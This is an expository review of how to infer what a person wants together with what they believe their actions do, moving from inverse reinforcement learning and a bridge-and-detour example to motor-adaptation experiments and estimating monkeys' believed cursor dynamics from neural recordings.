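# Learning what a person believes about how their actions work, together with what they want

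## What a person believes their actions do, and why it matters for inferring reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring what a person wants from what they do. An observer, usually a computer program, records the situations the person faces and the actions they choose. It then searches for a reward function, a numerical description of what the person wants, under which those choices make sense. Economists do much the same thing and call it dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both traditions in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, with examples including Danish car buyers and a model that learned route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips.

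Most of these methods assume that the person knows how the world responds to their actions, but people are often wrong about that. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) mentions hitting a tennis ball into the net and skidding on an icy road, and cites an older finding that people's intuitions about thrown objects are closer to Aristotle's physics than to Newton's. An observer who ignores such errors can reach absurd conclusions. In an example from *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), someone stands in a bike lane without having noticed that it is one. If the observer assumes the person knows everything about the street, the person seems to want a bicycle to hit them. To avoid such mistakes, the observer can estimate what the person thinks their actions do, as well as what the person wants.

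### States, actions and soft-optimal choice

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process. A state *s* describes the situation at one moment, such as a position on a map, and an action *a* is something the person can do there. The transition probability T(s′ | s, a) is the chance that doing *a* in *s* leads to the next state s′. The reward R(s, a, s′) measures how much the person likes that step, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later rewards. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

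A flawless planner would always take the action with the highest long-run value. Real people don't, and a model that gives every other action a probability of zero breaks down at the first odd choice. The common repair is the soft-optimal policy:

π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′)

The sum runs over all the actions a′ available to the person in *s*. Q(s, a), the soft Q-function, is the long-run value of taking *a* in *s* and choosing by the same rule from then on. The probability of an action rises exponentially with its value. If one action's value is 1 higher than another's, the person favours it by odds of about 2.7 to 1; if it is 5 higher, the odds are about 148 to 1. The person therefore rarely makes mistakes that lose much value, and chooses almost evenly between actions of nearly equal value.

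The values themselves come from the soft Bellman equation, named after Richard Bellman, who developed this way of solving problems step by step:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

The first line sums over the states an action might lead to. It adds the reward for reaching each state to the discounted value of being there, then averages the results, weighted by their probabilities. The second line sums over actions and gives the value of being in a state. It works as a smoothed maximum, close to the best Q when one action is much better than the rest and 0.69 above it when two actions tie. The ordinary Bellman equation uses a plain maximum there. Each line depends on the other, so a solver starts from any guess at V and alternates between them. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of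 Rewards and Dynamics*, prove that for γ below 1 the values converge to a single solution.

Different fields interpret the randomness differently. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a way of treating suboptimal actions as random mistakes. In the econometric tradition, choices look random only because the person responds to something the observer can't see, not because they make mistakes. Rawat and Rust show that both interpretations lead to the same choice probabilities. The formula above has no parameter for the amount of noise because behaviour can't determine both the noise level and the scale of the rewards, since doubling both leaves behaviour unchanged. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) follows the standard practice of fixing the noise level at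 1 and measuring rewards in those units.

### True dynamics and believed dynamics

In these equations, the transition probabilities T describe how the world works. But a person can only plan with the probabilities they believe, so T as written above represents both the true probabilities and the believed ones, and we need to separate the two.

The *true dynamics*, which keep the letter T, are how states actually change in response to actions. A person's *internal model* is their working picture of how their actions change the environment, and the *believed dynamics*, B(s′ | s, a), are the transition probabilities in that picture. Planning runs on B:

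Q(s, a) = Σ B(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

The true dynamics, T, determine what happens only after the person has acted. Herman and colleagues already used separate symbols for the true dynamics and the person's belief about them, and noted that a false belief leads to a wrong policy.

Reddy and colleagues built a method on the fact that, when T and B differ, an action can be poor in the real world and still near-optimal under the person's own internal model. The person may plan well, but from wrong beliefs about what their actions do. These beliefs are hard to infer because a recording of behaviour contains the state, the action and what happened next, but not what the person *expected* to happen next. Fitting a model to the recorded transitions recovers T, so evidence about B has to come from the person's choices.

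### A bridge and a detour

A traveller gets a reward of 10 for reaching a town. She can take a detour, which is certain to get her there but reduces her reward by 4, or cross a bridge, which doesn't reduce it. If she takes the bridge, there is a chance *q* that she falls, never reaches the town and suffers a loss of L. An observer sees her take the detour and wants to infer L, her private dislike of falling.

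The detour is worth 10 − 4 = 6. The bridge is worth 10(1 − q) − qL, which rearranges to 10 − q(10 + L). So the detour is the better choice when

q(10 + L) > 4

Suppose the true chance of falling is 0.05. An observer who uses that number concludes that 10 + L exceeds 80, so L exceeds 70, which means the traveller dreads a fall more than seven times as much as she values the town. But if she believes the chance is 0.30, 10 + L need only exceed 13.3, and the observer can conclude only that L exceeds about 3.3. The lower bound on L inferred from the same choice differs by a factor of 21 between the two beliefs.

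When L is 20, the bridge is actually worth 8.5 and the detour 6, so she loses 2.5 by taking the detour. But she believes the bridge is worth only 1, which makes the detour look better by 5. A soft-optimal traveller with her beliefs takes the detour 99.3% of the time, while one with the same L and the true *q* takes it 7.6% of the time. An observer who holds *q* at 0.05 can dismiss one detour as chance, but after three or four will start raising their estimate of L.

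The difference matters when someone acts on the estimate. If L is above 70, a helpful companion would keep her off the bridge. If L is 20 and her *q* is wrong, a helpful companion would instead tell her the true risk, which would leave her better off by 2.5 per trip on average. One detour isn't enough to tell which case applies, and how to separate *q* from L with more data is another problem.

### Other reasons to take the detour

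Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, classify human errors by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time. They model mistaken dynamics by altering the transition probabilities. For the illusion of control, they raise each true probability to a power *n* and rescale, so a large *n* makes the most likely outcome nearly certain and a small *n* makes the outcomes more equally likely. In the bridge example, an *n* of about 0.29 turns a true probability of 0.05 into a believed 0.30. For pessimism, they shift probability towards bad outcomes, with bigger shifts for worse outcomes. This makes inference harder for an observer, because the traveller's *q* then depends on her L, and belief and reward are no longer separate unknowns.

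Random error changes a person's choice without changing *q*. A traveller who knows the true risk and has an L of 20 still takes the detour on about one trip in thirteen, and from that trip alone an observer can't tell her from the traveller who believes the risk is 0.30. Repeated trips make it possible to tell them apart, because random errors vary from trip to trip while a false belief biases every choice in the same direction.

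An observer cannot always make up for a person's false beliefs by assuming the person is noisier. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) tested this approach on simulated feedback, fitting the noise level first and then inferring the reward. Fitting the noise helped when the simulated person was short-sighted, but not when the person misjudged the chances of good and bad events. In Chan and colleagues' own simulations, treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy could leave the observer further from the truth than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior guess. Relying on simulation is a real limitation, but it is hard to avoid because nobody has a real person's true reward function to check the answer against.

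Short-sighted planning changes the discount factor, or the number of steps the person looks ahead. Suppose a fall would happen immediately, while the town is three steps away and the detour's drawback is a steep climb just before the town. A traveller with the right *q* and an L of 20, who halves the value of everything with each step, values the bridge at 0.19 and the detour at 0.25, so she narrowly prefers the detour. If the climb moves to the start of the detour, she switches to the bridge, whereas a far-sighted traveller who believes the risk of falling is 0.30 takes the detour wherever the climb is.

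A person can also know how the world works but be wrong about its present state. Suppose 30% of travellers fall off iced planks and 5% fall off dry ones. A traveller knows this but wrongly thinks the planks are iced today, so she still plans as if her chance of falling were 0.30. Her error is in her belief state, which is her probability distribution over the present state of a world she only partly sees. Looking at the planks would correct her error, but a traveller with mistaken beliefs about the dynamics would still assume a 0.30 chance after seeing that the planks are dry.

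Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, show that one short walk can have several explanations. In one example, a person takes a long route to a vegetarian cafe and passes a closed noodle shop on the way. The person may be avoiding a shorter route that passes a tempting donut shop, may have wandered, or may have wanted noodles and thought the shop was open. When the researchers asked 40 people to explain the walk in their own words, false beliefs and plain preferences ranked above temptation.

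Whether a false belief is about the state or the dynamics is partly the modeller's choice. Rane and colleagues describe Alice, whose favourite bakery lies in a closed courtyard. She could reach it through some nearby buildings, but she doesn't know they are unlocked, so she settles for fast food. If the modeller treats the locks as part of the state, Alice is wrong about the present state. If the modeller treats them as a fixed feature of the map, she is wrong about what walking into a building does. Either way, an observer who assumes she has full knowledge concludes that she prefers fast food. In a maze version of the story, a simulated walker reached her preferred goal in only one of three mazes, because in the other two she didn't realise she could walk through certain gaps. A method that estimated only reward confidently concluded that she preferred the other goal. A method that also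 estimated her beliefs about the maze inferred her preference correctly.

Sometimes a person knows the true dynamics but plans with a simpler model. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2021) proposes that people choose which causes and effects to keep in mind by balancing how well the resulting plan works in the real task against a penalty for each item included. In the first experiment, 161 participants steered a dot through twelve mazes and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They reported greater awareness of the obstacles that the theory counts as worth including. These ratings are indirect evidence because they rely on memory, but ignorance of the maze can't explain them because every obstacle was in plain view.

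Suppose the bridge has a handrail, without which the chance of falling would be 0.30. The traveller knows about the rail and would put the risk at 0.05 if asked, but she leaves the rail out when she plans. With L at 20, remembering it would gain her 2.5, so leaving it out is reasonable if the mental effort of remembering outweighs that gain. If the penalty for the detour doubles to 8, the gain rises to 6.5, and a traveller who weighs the effort at between 2.5 and 6.5 will now remember the rail and cross the bridge. A traveller who believes the risk is 0.30 will still take the detour, because she values it at 2 and the bridge at 1.

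When a person's plan leaves something out, it can also produce behaviour that an adjusted reward fails to reproduce. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated a driver on a grid where a car on ice slides sideways with probability 0.4. The driver tends to leave ice out of the plan, and so drives as if slipping were impossible. They then fitted ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to the driver's routes. The method started with the true rewards for reaching the goal and hitting obstacles, and could adjust the noise, the discount rate and an extra bonus for driving on ice between traffic cones. The fitted driver was noisier than the original and sometimes missed the goal. It also kept mostly to one of two ice patches that the original had used about equally. They chose this scenario to show that such a failure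 can happen, so it does not show how often it happens. In the bridge example, by contrast, an adjusted reward with L above 70 fits the single detour.

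## Measuring forward models by changing the physics of a movement

An observer couldn't tell from one detour whether the traveller feared falling or misjudged the bridge. In a laboratory, an experimenter can remove much of that uncertainty by setting the goal. If someone has agreed to move a cursor to a target, the observer already knows roughly what they want, so their mistakes are evidence about what they think their movements do. The experimenter then changes the physics, for example by having a robot push the person's hand. The believed dynamics B lag behind while the true dynamics T change at once. The difference between them appears in the person's first errors, in how they adapt, and in the opposite errors they make when the physics returns to normal.

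Researchers who study movement care mostly about one part of the internal model, the forward model, which predicts the result of a motor command before feedback arrives. The brain needs some way to predict because muscles are slow and nerve signals take time to travel, as Almani, Lazzari and colleagues (2025) explain in their review *Embodied sensorimotor control*. They also describe nerve fibres that seem to carry copies of motor commands towards the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. An inverse model takes a desired movement and gives the command that should produce it, so it is a kind of policy. Researchers still disagree about whether people's errors change their forward model or their policy.

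### Reaching through a force field

Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi (1994), in *Adaptive Representation of Dynamics during Learning of a Motor Task*, asked eight people to hold the handle of a light robot arm and move a cursor to targets 10 cm away. With the robot's motors off, people moved their hands in nearly straight lines. With the motors on, the robot pushed the hand with a force that depended on its velocity:

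f_x = −10.1 v_x − 11.2 v_y

f_y = −11.2 v_x + 11.1 v_y

When a hand moves along the x axis at 0.3 metres per second, the field pushes against its motion with 3.0 newtons and sideways with 3.4 newtons. The field exerts no force on a hand at rest, so people could not tell whether it was on until they started to move.

When people first reached in the field, it pushed their hands off course, and they hooked back towards the target. They then made 1,000 reaches with the field on, except for 24 in every 250, when the experimenters switched it off without warning. On these reaches, called catch trials, the experimenters also hid the cursor so that people couldn't steer by sight.

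With practice the hooks disappeared, and every participant's paths became steadily more like the ones they had made without the field. Near the end, many said they no longer felt the field. On catch trials, though, their paths now bent the other way, roughly mirroring their first errors, because they were pushing against a force that was no longer there. This opposite error, called the aftereffect, grew with practice.

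The aftereffect rules out the simpler explanation that people improved by tensing their muscles to stiffen the arm. Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi calculated that about three times the normal stiffness would almost cancel the field's effect. But a stiff arm would also move straight on catch trials. In their simulation, an arm whose controller had no model of the field produced hooks much like people's first ones. When they gave the controller a model of the field and then switched the field off, the hooks reversed.

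Aftereffects can also reveal when people expect a force. In *Adaptation to Delayed Force Perturbations in Reaching Movements*, Levy, Pressman and colleagues (2010) made the force lag 50 milliseconds behind the hand's velocity for one group. On catch trials, that group's deviations from a straight line shifted in time compared with those of people who had trained without the lag, which shows that the group had learned something about the force's timing.

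### What people expect where they haven't practised

Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi's participants practised with the hand in an area to the right. They also showed aftereffects when they switched to an area on the left, so they hadn't just memorised the force that went with each position and speed they had tried.

A person could sensibly extend the lesson to a new arm position in at least two ways. They might expect the same forces on the hand, as when stirring a tin of paint, which resists the hand in the same way wherever it stands. Or they might expect the same twisting forces at the shoulder and elbow, which would push the hand in a different direction once the arm's posture changed. The experimenters built a field for each rule, and the two fields were almost identical on the right but almost unrelated on the left.

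People generalised what they had learned in terms of their joints. One typical participant had trained in the field that stayed constant at the hand. On the left, this participant's reaches were almost normal in the joint-based field, with a correlation of 0.91 with undisturbed reaches, but the correlation was only 0.62 in the field used for training. All eight participants did better on the left with the joint-based field. Someone who learned to stir paint this way would have the wrong expectation if the tin were moved. An observer who wants to estimate B therefore has to know how people generalise as well as what they have experienced.

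However, the experimenters set only part of the goal, because they chose the targets but gave no instructions about the path. They inferred that people wanted a straight path because people returned to one. This inference about reward could be wrong if the best path depends on the physics. *What is the nature of motor adaptation to dynamic perturbations?* tested the prediction that aftereffects should nearly mirror the first errors, and the paths of 22 participants did not fit it. Its discussion considers models in which people work out a new best movement for the new physics. If they do, the shape of an aftereffect reflects both a new choice of path and a new belief about forces, and an observer who assumes the desired path is unchanged will attribute the whole change to belief.

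### Two rates of learning

Catch trials disturb what they measure, because people make errors on them and learn from those errors. An error clamp mostly avoids this. The robot holds the hand in a narrow channel straight to the target, and the experimenter records how hard the person pushes against the side. Smith, Ghazizadeh and Shadmehr (2006) kept sideways movement below 0.6 mm this way in *Interacting Adaptive Processes with Different Timescales Underlie Short-Term Motor Learning*. They compared each push with the force that would have cancelled the field, scoring no compensation as 0 and complete compensation as 1.

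They used the clamp to test a model with two learning processes. The output on trial *n*, x(n), is the sum of a fast part and a slow part, and the error e(n) is the gap between the disturbance d(n) and the output:

x(n) = x_f(n) + x_s(n)

e(n) = d(n) − x(n)

x_f(n+1) = α_f x_f(n) + β_f e(n)

x_s(n+1) = α_s x_s(n) + β_s e(n)

Each α is the fraction of a process that carries over to the next trial, and each β is the fraction of the error that the process learns from. Researchers still use the model. For example, *Behaviourally driven closed-loop beta-tACS enhances beta activity and motor behaviour*, a brain-stimulation experiment, fits the same equations but requires the fast process to learn more from each error and retain less than the slow process.

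Smith and colleagues' best fit was α_f = 0.59, β_f = 0.21, α_s = 0.992 and β_s = 0.02. The table applies those values to long training in one field (d = 1), then 15 trials in the opposite field (d = −1), then clamp trials with the error held at zero.

| Point in the sequence | Fast | Slow | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial in the field | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second trial | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| Fourth trial | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
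| After long training | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| After 15 trials in the opposite field | −0.44 | 0.27 | −0.17 |
| After 2 clamp trials | −0.15 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| After 8 clamp trials | −0.01 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| After 90 clamp trials | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The fast process does most of the early learning, but by the end of training the slow process provides most of the compensation. The opposite field then pushes the fast process below zero, while much of the slow process remains. During the clamp, the fast process fades within a few trials, leaving the slow process, so the old compensation returns even though there is no error to learn from. A learner with a single process would drift towards zero and never return to the original compensation.

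The fourteen participants behaved as the two-rate model predicts. Their compensation was zero or negative at the start of the clamp, rose over the next ten to twenty trials, and then slowly declined. This happened whether they had experienced the clockwise or the anticlockwise field first.

A belief is hard to infer from behaviour when the output crosses zero, because a person who has learned two opposing lessons then moves just like someone who has learned neither. Only the following trials distinguish the two. Even a full record of behaviour does not fully determine how the learning processes are connected. Smith and colleagues point out that two processes learning side by side can produce exactly the same movements as a chain in which the slow process learns from the fast one. They suggest combining behaviour with brain recordings or studies of brain damage to separate the two arrangements.

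### Choosing between remembered contexts

Heald, Lengyel and Wolpert (2021) gave a different explanation for changes of this kind. In their contextual inference model, a person keeps a separate memory for each situation and estimates the probability of being in each one. The movement is an average of what the memories would each produce, weighted by those probabilities. *Between-Trial Forgetting Due to Interference and Time in Motor Adaptation* describes one of several earlier models in which a cue selects among memories. Its cue identifies the current task, which the person has to infer in the contextual inference model.

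Suppose someone has learned to aim 30° to one side to cancel a cursor's rotation, and is 90% sure that the rotation is still on. They will aim at 27°. If a short break lowers their confidence to 60%, they will aim at 18°, even though they have forgotten nothing. On this account, the traveller's mistake about iced planks is the closer parallel, because the person knows how each situation works but is unsure which one they are in. An observer who models only one set of believed dynamics would attribute the 9° drop to a change in B, when it came from a change in the belief state.

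*Implicit sensorimotor adaptation comprises distinct mechanisms for action selection and execution* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested this account against one with fixed rates of forgetting. People reached with a rotated cursor and took three one-minute breaks. In one group, the cursor appeared 1.5 seconds after each movement, in a position that depended on where the person had reached. That group's correction fell by 6.8° (about 35%) after the first break, but by only about 2° after each of the other two. This fits contextual inference, because people should become surer of the new situation with experience.

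A second group saw clamped feedback: the cursor followed a fixed path at an angle to the target wherever the hand went. (Here the experimenter fixes the visual error, whereas the robot's channel removes it.) People in this group knew that they should ignore the cursor, but their reaches drifted anyway, and each break cut the drift by about 4°. A model of the cerebellum with one layer whose learning fades quickly and one whose learning lasts reproduces that constant loss. The comparison between models is uneven, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, because contextual inference requires some relation between reach and feedback and so can't meaningfully simulate clamped feedback. The cerebellar model could simulate the first group's task, but it failed to reproduce the results. Both kinds of learning may well operate in an ordinary reaching task, but nobody has yet measured how much each contributes.

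### From an aftereffect to a forward model

It is easy to go straight from "people show an aftereffect" to "people have changed their forward model". The inference needs four premises:

1. The person is still trying to reach the same target.
2. They prepared the movement before they could sense that the physics had changed back.
3. The movement differs because of what they have learned about the results of their commands, and not because of a stiffer arm, a habit of repeating recent movements or a deliberate strategy.
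4. They choose a command by consulting a forward model and picking the command with the best predicted result.

The experimenter's instructions support premise 1, and surprise catch trials support premise 2. The force-field aftereffects are evidence against the possibility that people only stiffened their arms. This leaves open whether people used a deliberate strategy and whether premise 4 holds. Premise 4 is the weakest premise, and Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi didn't rely on it. They used "internal model" to mean a model of the ideal controller, which is an inverse model. Their evidence shows that people changed how they turned a goal into a command, which they could have done with or without consulting a prediction.

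### Deliberate re-aiming

Strategy is a particular concern in visuomotor rotation experiments, where the cursor moves at an angle to the hand. Someone who sees the cursor land 30° clockwise of the target can deliberately aim 30° anticlockwise. To exclude this strategy, experimenters tell people that the rotation is gone and ask them to reach straight for the target. Researchers call the remaining correction "implicit".

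Wang and colleagues checked that people can follow such an instruction. They introduced a 70° rotation suddenly, told participants about it and gave them 20 trials to correct for it. When asked to reach straight for the target, participants showed hardly any aftereffect. They understood the rotation well enough to correct for it, and could stop correcting when asked. A missing aftereffect is therefore poor evidence that someone has learned nothing about the dynamics.

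In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues raised the rotation by half a degree per trial to 70°, then lowered it to 25°. They delayed the cursor by 1.5 seconds, which nearly abolishes the automatic correction that clamped feedback produces. People still showed aftereffects of 10° to 14°. Wang and colleagues propose that people attribute part of the error to the screen and part to their own bodies. When people are told that the rotation is gone, they stop correcting for the part they attributed to the screen but keep correcting for what they take to be their own bias.

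To test this, they told one group in detail how the rotation would grow, and another only that people's reaches tend to drift when they can't see their hands. Both groups then experienced the same gradual rotation. Compared with the first experiment, the aftereffect was 6.4° smaller in the group that expected a rotation and 9.2° larger in the group that expected to drift. If the aftereffect were a habit or a response to reward, it should have been about the same in both groups.

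Some people might have kept using a conscious strategy, but the earlier 70° test and the effect of the cover story make that unlikely to explain the whole result. A bigger problem for measurement is that the same physical experience can leave aftereffects of quite different sizes, depending on where people think the error came from. An aftereffect measures only the part of a learned correction that the person expects to keep needing.

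### Does the error change a prediction or a policy?

In *Did We Get Sensorimotor Adaptation Wrong?*, Hadjiosif, Krakauer and Haith (2021) dispute premise 4. They accept that people may have forward models, but argue that implicit adaptation doesn't use them to choose commands. In their account, an error changes the policy directly, so if the hand went too far left, the next command for that target goes further right. Both theories predict much the same behaviour in an ordinary rotation task, so Hadjiosif and colleagues reversed the cursor left to right, as in a mirror.

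Suppose the target is 10° to the right of the mirror line. A person reaches 10° right, the cursor goes 10° left, and the error is 20°. If they correct a tenth of the error in the usual direction, they next reach 12° right and the cursor goes 12° left. The reach after that is 14.2° right. Each correction makes the next error larger because the reversal has flipped the relation between command and error. *Learning course adjustments during arm movements with reversed sensitivity derivatives* explains in the same way why people find reversing goggles harder than goggles that only shift the view, since the old direction of correction still works with a shift.

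A forward model might get out of this trap. The person has now seen that a reach to the right sends the cursor left, and could use this to choose a reach to the left. For example, a forward model might predict the cursor's angle by multiplying the reach angle by a factor that starts at 1 and moves a tenth of the remaining distance towards the correct value, −1, on each trial. The person's reaches would at first go wrong in the same direction as before. The factor would turn negative after seven trials, and after some very inaccurate reaches around the switch, the person would settle on the correct side. After twenty trials they would reach 13° left, close to the correct 10°.

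But this depends on what the forward model can represent. If it can only add a constant to the reach, the calculation gives 12° and then 14.2°, the same values as direct policy learning. Adaptation in the wrong direction therefore doesn't refute every forward model. Hadjiosif and colleagues recognise that both theories can produce it, so they examined how the failures develop. They found a pattern that fits direct policy learning and not planning with an updated forward model. Their result is strong evidence that a flexible forward model doesn't guide implicit adaptation, but weaker evidence against a rigid one.

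One objection is that the mirror task mixes several kinds of learning. According to *Fundamental processes in sensorimotor learning*, a review, people's reports of where they meant to aim account for over 90% of what they learn under a mirror reversal. A conscious strategy that large could distort any estimate of the small implicit part. *Implicit adaptation to mirror reversal is in the correct coordinate system but the wrong direction* (2021) addressed this objection and, as its title indicates, implicit adaptation still went the wrong way. The objection was reasonable, but the result does not overturn Hadjiosif and colleagues' central observation.

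Practice doesn't clearly correct the forward model either. Wilterson and Taylor (2021), in *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training*, followed people over five days and found that the implicit part of their adaptation levelled off despite the extra training. But the participants in *Learning course adjustments during arm movements with reversed sensitivity derivatives* did learn to adjust correctly when a target jumped in mid-reach, and after training many of their movements showed no sign of a response in the wrong direction. So people can learn the reversed relation well enough to use it quickly. It remains open whether they do this by revising the process behind ordinary implicit adaptation or by building a new skill alongside it.

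In *Implicit processes do not contribute to learning to reach in small mirror reversed visuomotor environments*, Heirani Moghaddam, Cressman and Manson (2026) tested a mirror reversal that shifted the cursor no more than an ordinary rotation does. They placed targets 10° to either side of the body's midline, so that a mirrored cursor would miss by 20°. Half of their 42 participants learned this reversal and the other half learned a 20° rotation. People can learn small rotations implicitly, but the researchers concluded that implicit processes did not help with the small reversal. The size of the distortion therefore can't be the whole reason people fail to learn reversals implicitly. The finding is evidence against a flexible forward model that automatically guides reaching. It doesn't establish direct policy learning, because a rigid forward model wouldn't help people learn the reversal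 either.

### Measuring the prediction itself

A better test of a forward model would measure what someone predicts without requiring them to choose a command that reaches a target. Wolpert, Ghahramani and Jordan (1995) ran a similar test in *An Internal Model for Sensorimotor Integration*. Participants saw their hand at the start, moved it in the dark, and then indicated where they thought it was. They overestimated how far it had moved. The overestimate grew during roughly the first second of movement and then shrank, and it changed when forces helped or resisted the hand.

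Wolpert and colleagues reproduced this pattern with a model that combines a forward model's prediction with feedback from the senses. Early in the movement the estimate depends heavily on the prediction, so an error in the forward model makes the estimate increasingly wrong. Later, feedback corrects the estimate. A change in policy can't easily explain the pattern, because people were reporting a position and had no target to hit. The result supports the idea that people use forward models to keep track of the body, which is compatible with Hadjiosif and colleagues' claim about how people choose commands.

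Forward models may also supply the error that drives adaptation. *Evidence for an efferent-based prediction contributing to implicit motor adaptation* (Szarka, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people moved a cursor by pushing on a handle that stayed still. On some trials the cursor followed a fixed path at an angle to the target, and participants knew to ignore it. They adapted implicitly even though the hand never moved. Szarka and colleagues take this as evidence that a prediction based on the outgoing command contributes to the error signal.

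That is a problem for any theory in which the error comes only from feeling the hand move. Tsay, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding implicit sensorimotor adaptation as a process of proprioceptive re-alignment*, had proposed that people adapt to bring the felt position of the hand back in line with the goal. In their theory, a misleading cursor changes where people feel their hand is, which is an error in the belief state. Szarka and colleagues' result suggests that felt movement is not the only source of the error, but it doesn't show which of the two theories is right about what the error then changes. A person could use a forward model to notice that something went wrong and still correct the policy directly.

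For an observer inferring reward, the choice between those theories matters most when the person's goal changes. If people plan with a forward model, believed dynamics estimated from reaches to one target should help predict what they do when they want something else. If they adjust a policy directly, the same estimate may fit the practised reaches but fail on a new goal, and the observer could then mistake an unchanged habit for a new preference. Testing the estimate on an unpractised goal, with the physics held fixed, would reveal this problem.

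## Estimating a believed cursor mapping from neural activity

In a reaching experiment, the observer sees where the hand went but not the whole command that the brain sent to the muscles. The person both sees and feels their arm move, and the observer doesn't know how they combine the two senses. A brain-computer interface removes much of this uncertainty. Electrodes record a few dozen neurons, and a computer turns their activity into cursor movements. The experimenter chooses the rule for this conversion, called the brain-computer interface mapping, and so knows the true dynamics exactly. Only the recorded neurons drive the cursor, and the user can follow it only by sight.

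*Learning an Internal Dynamics Model from Control Demonstration* (Golub, Chase and Yu, 2013) used such an interface to estimate what a monkey believed about its cursor. It reversed the usual procedure of inverse reinforcement learning by taking the goal as known and solving for the believed dynamics. The resulting internal model explained the monkey's neural activity better than the true mapping did. *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control* (Golub, Yu and Chase, 2015) developed the method, called internal model estimation, and tested it on two monkeys.

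### A cursor with known physics

Each monkey had a grid of 96 electrodes in the part of its motor cortex that controls the arm. The electrodes picked up an average of 26 usable units per session in monkey A and 39 in monkey C, where a unit is a single neuron or several that the electrodes couldn't tell apart. With its arms restrained, the monkey changed its neural activity to move a cursor from the centre of a screen to one of 16 targets in a ring, 72 to 85 mm away. It got water for each success. Both monkeys succeeded on nearly every trial, and on average they reached the target in less than a second.

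Every 33 milliseconds, the computer updated the cursor's position p and velocity v:

p(t) = p(t−1) + v(t−1) Δ

v(t) = M u(t) + m

Here Δ is the 33-millisecond step, and u(t) lists each unit's average spike count over the last five steps. Under the matrix M, each spike from a given unit pushes the cursor in a fixed direction by a fixed amount. The velocity is the sum of these pushes plus a constant, m, which roughly cancels the units' resting activity. The experimenters set M at the start of each day, usually using 40 to 50 trials that showed how each unit's firing varied with the direction of the target. The monkey could learn about M only by watching the cursor.

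### From a delayed view to an intended movement

The monkeys saw the cursor's position after a delay, which Golub and colleagues measured as the time from a target's appearance until the neural activity began to point towards it. The delay was 100 milliseconds in monkey A and 133 milliseconds in monkey C. A cursor moving at 100 mm per second travels 10 mm in 100 milliseconds, which is more than its own radius, so a monkey that aimed from the last position it had seen would aim from the wrong place.

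Both monkeys seem to have predicted the cursor's current position, which they had not yet seen. Golub and colleagues redrew each command from earlier and later cursor positions. The commands pointed most accurately at the target when they started from roughly the current position.

Internal model estimation describes such a prediction as a chain. At time t, the monkey starts from the last position and velocity it has seen, which are τ steps old. It then works forward through the commands it has issued since. For each step k from t − τ + 1 to t:

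p̃(k) = p̃(k−1) + ṽ(k−1) Δ

ṽ(k) = D̃ ṽ(k−1) + M̃ u(k) + m̃ + noise

The tilde marks what the monkey believes. M̃ contains the push that the monkey expects from each unit, and D̃ describes how much of the cursor's velocity the monkey expects to carry over from one step to the next. Here u(k) is the spike count in a single step, because D̃ does the smoothing. The two equations together are the believed dynamics B for this task. If they matched the computer's equations, the monkey's predictions would match the cursor's path.

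The method then assumes that the monkey aims straight at the target G from the position it has predicted:

G = p̃(t) + α(t) ṽ(t) + noise

The number α(t) is nonnegative and fitted separately for each moment. Multiplying the intended velocity by α(t) makes it reach the target, so the equation restricts the direction of the intended movement but not its speed.

An observer can't see the predicted positions or velocities, so a computer has to estimate them together with the parameters, using expectation maximisation. This method alternates between two calculations. The first uses the current guess at M̃ and the other parameters to work out which chains of predictions are likely, balancing following the believed equations against pointing at the target. The second adjusts the parameters to fit those chains. Golub and colleagues repeated this up to 5,000 times. Their 2013 version predicted only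 position and estimated the delay along with everything else, while the 2015 version also predicted velocity and fixed the delay at its measured value.

### Activity that is right for the wrong cursor

A monkey with one fixed false belief about the mapping can move the cursor straight to the target on most trials and along a wandering path on others. This is possible because dozens of units control only two dimensions of velocity, so many patterns of activity produce the same movement.

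Suppose two units drive a cursor along a line. The true velocity is u₁ + u₂, measuring each unit from its resting level, but the monkey believes it is u₁ + 3u₂. The monkey wants a velocity of 4, and could produce any of these patterns:

| Activity of the two units | Velocity the monkey expects | Velocity of the cursor |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 and 1 | 4 | 2 |
| −2 and 2 | 4 | 0 |

Every pattern in the table is correct given what the monkey believes. The first also works on the real cursor, because the monkey is wrong only about the second unit, which is at rest in that pattern.

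Golub and colleagues found a similar result in their recordings. They measured error as the angle by which the cursor would miss the target if it continued on its course, and counted any course that would touch the target as zero. They calculated this error for both the cursor's actual velocity and the velocity the monkey intended according to the fitted internal model. The fitted model explained about 65% of the error (70% in monkey A and 59% in monkey C). The intended velocity usually kept pointing at the target even when the cursor wandered, which is hard to explain if the monkey had lost interest.

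The parameters are chosen to make the neural activity point at the targets, so each model is bound to do well on the trials used to fit it. Golub and colleagues therefore tested each model on trials they had left out. They calculated the intended velocity on those trials from the neural activity and the delayed view of the cursor, without using the target's position. However, the left-out trials had the same 16 targets as the others, so they don't show whether the estimate would work for a goal the monkey had never practised.

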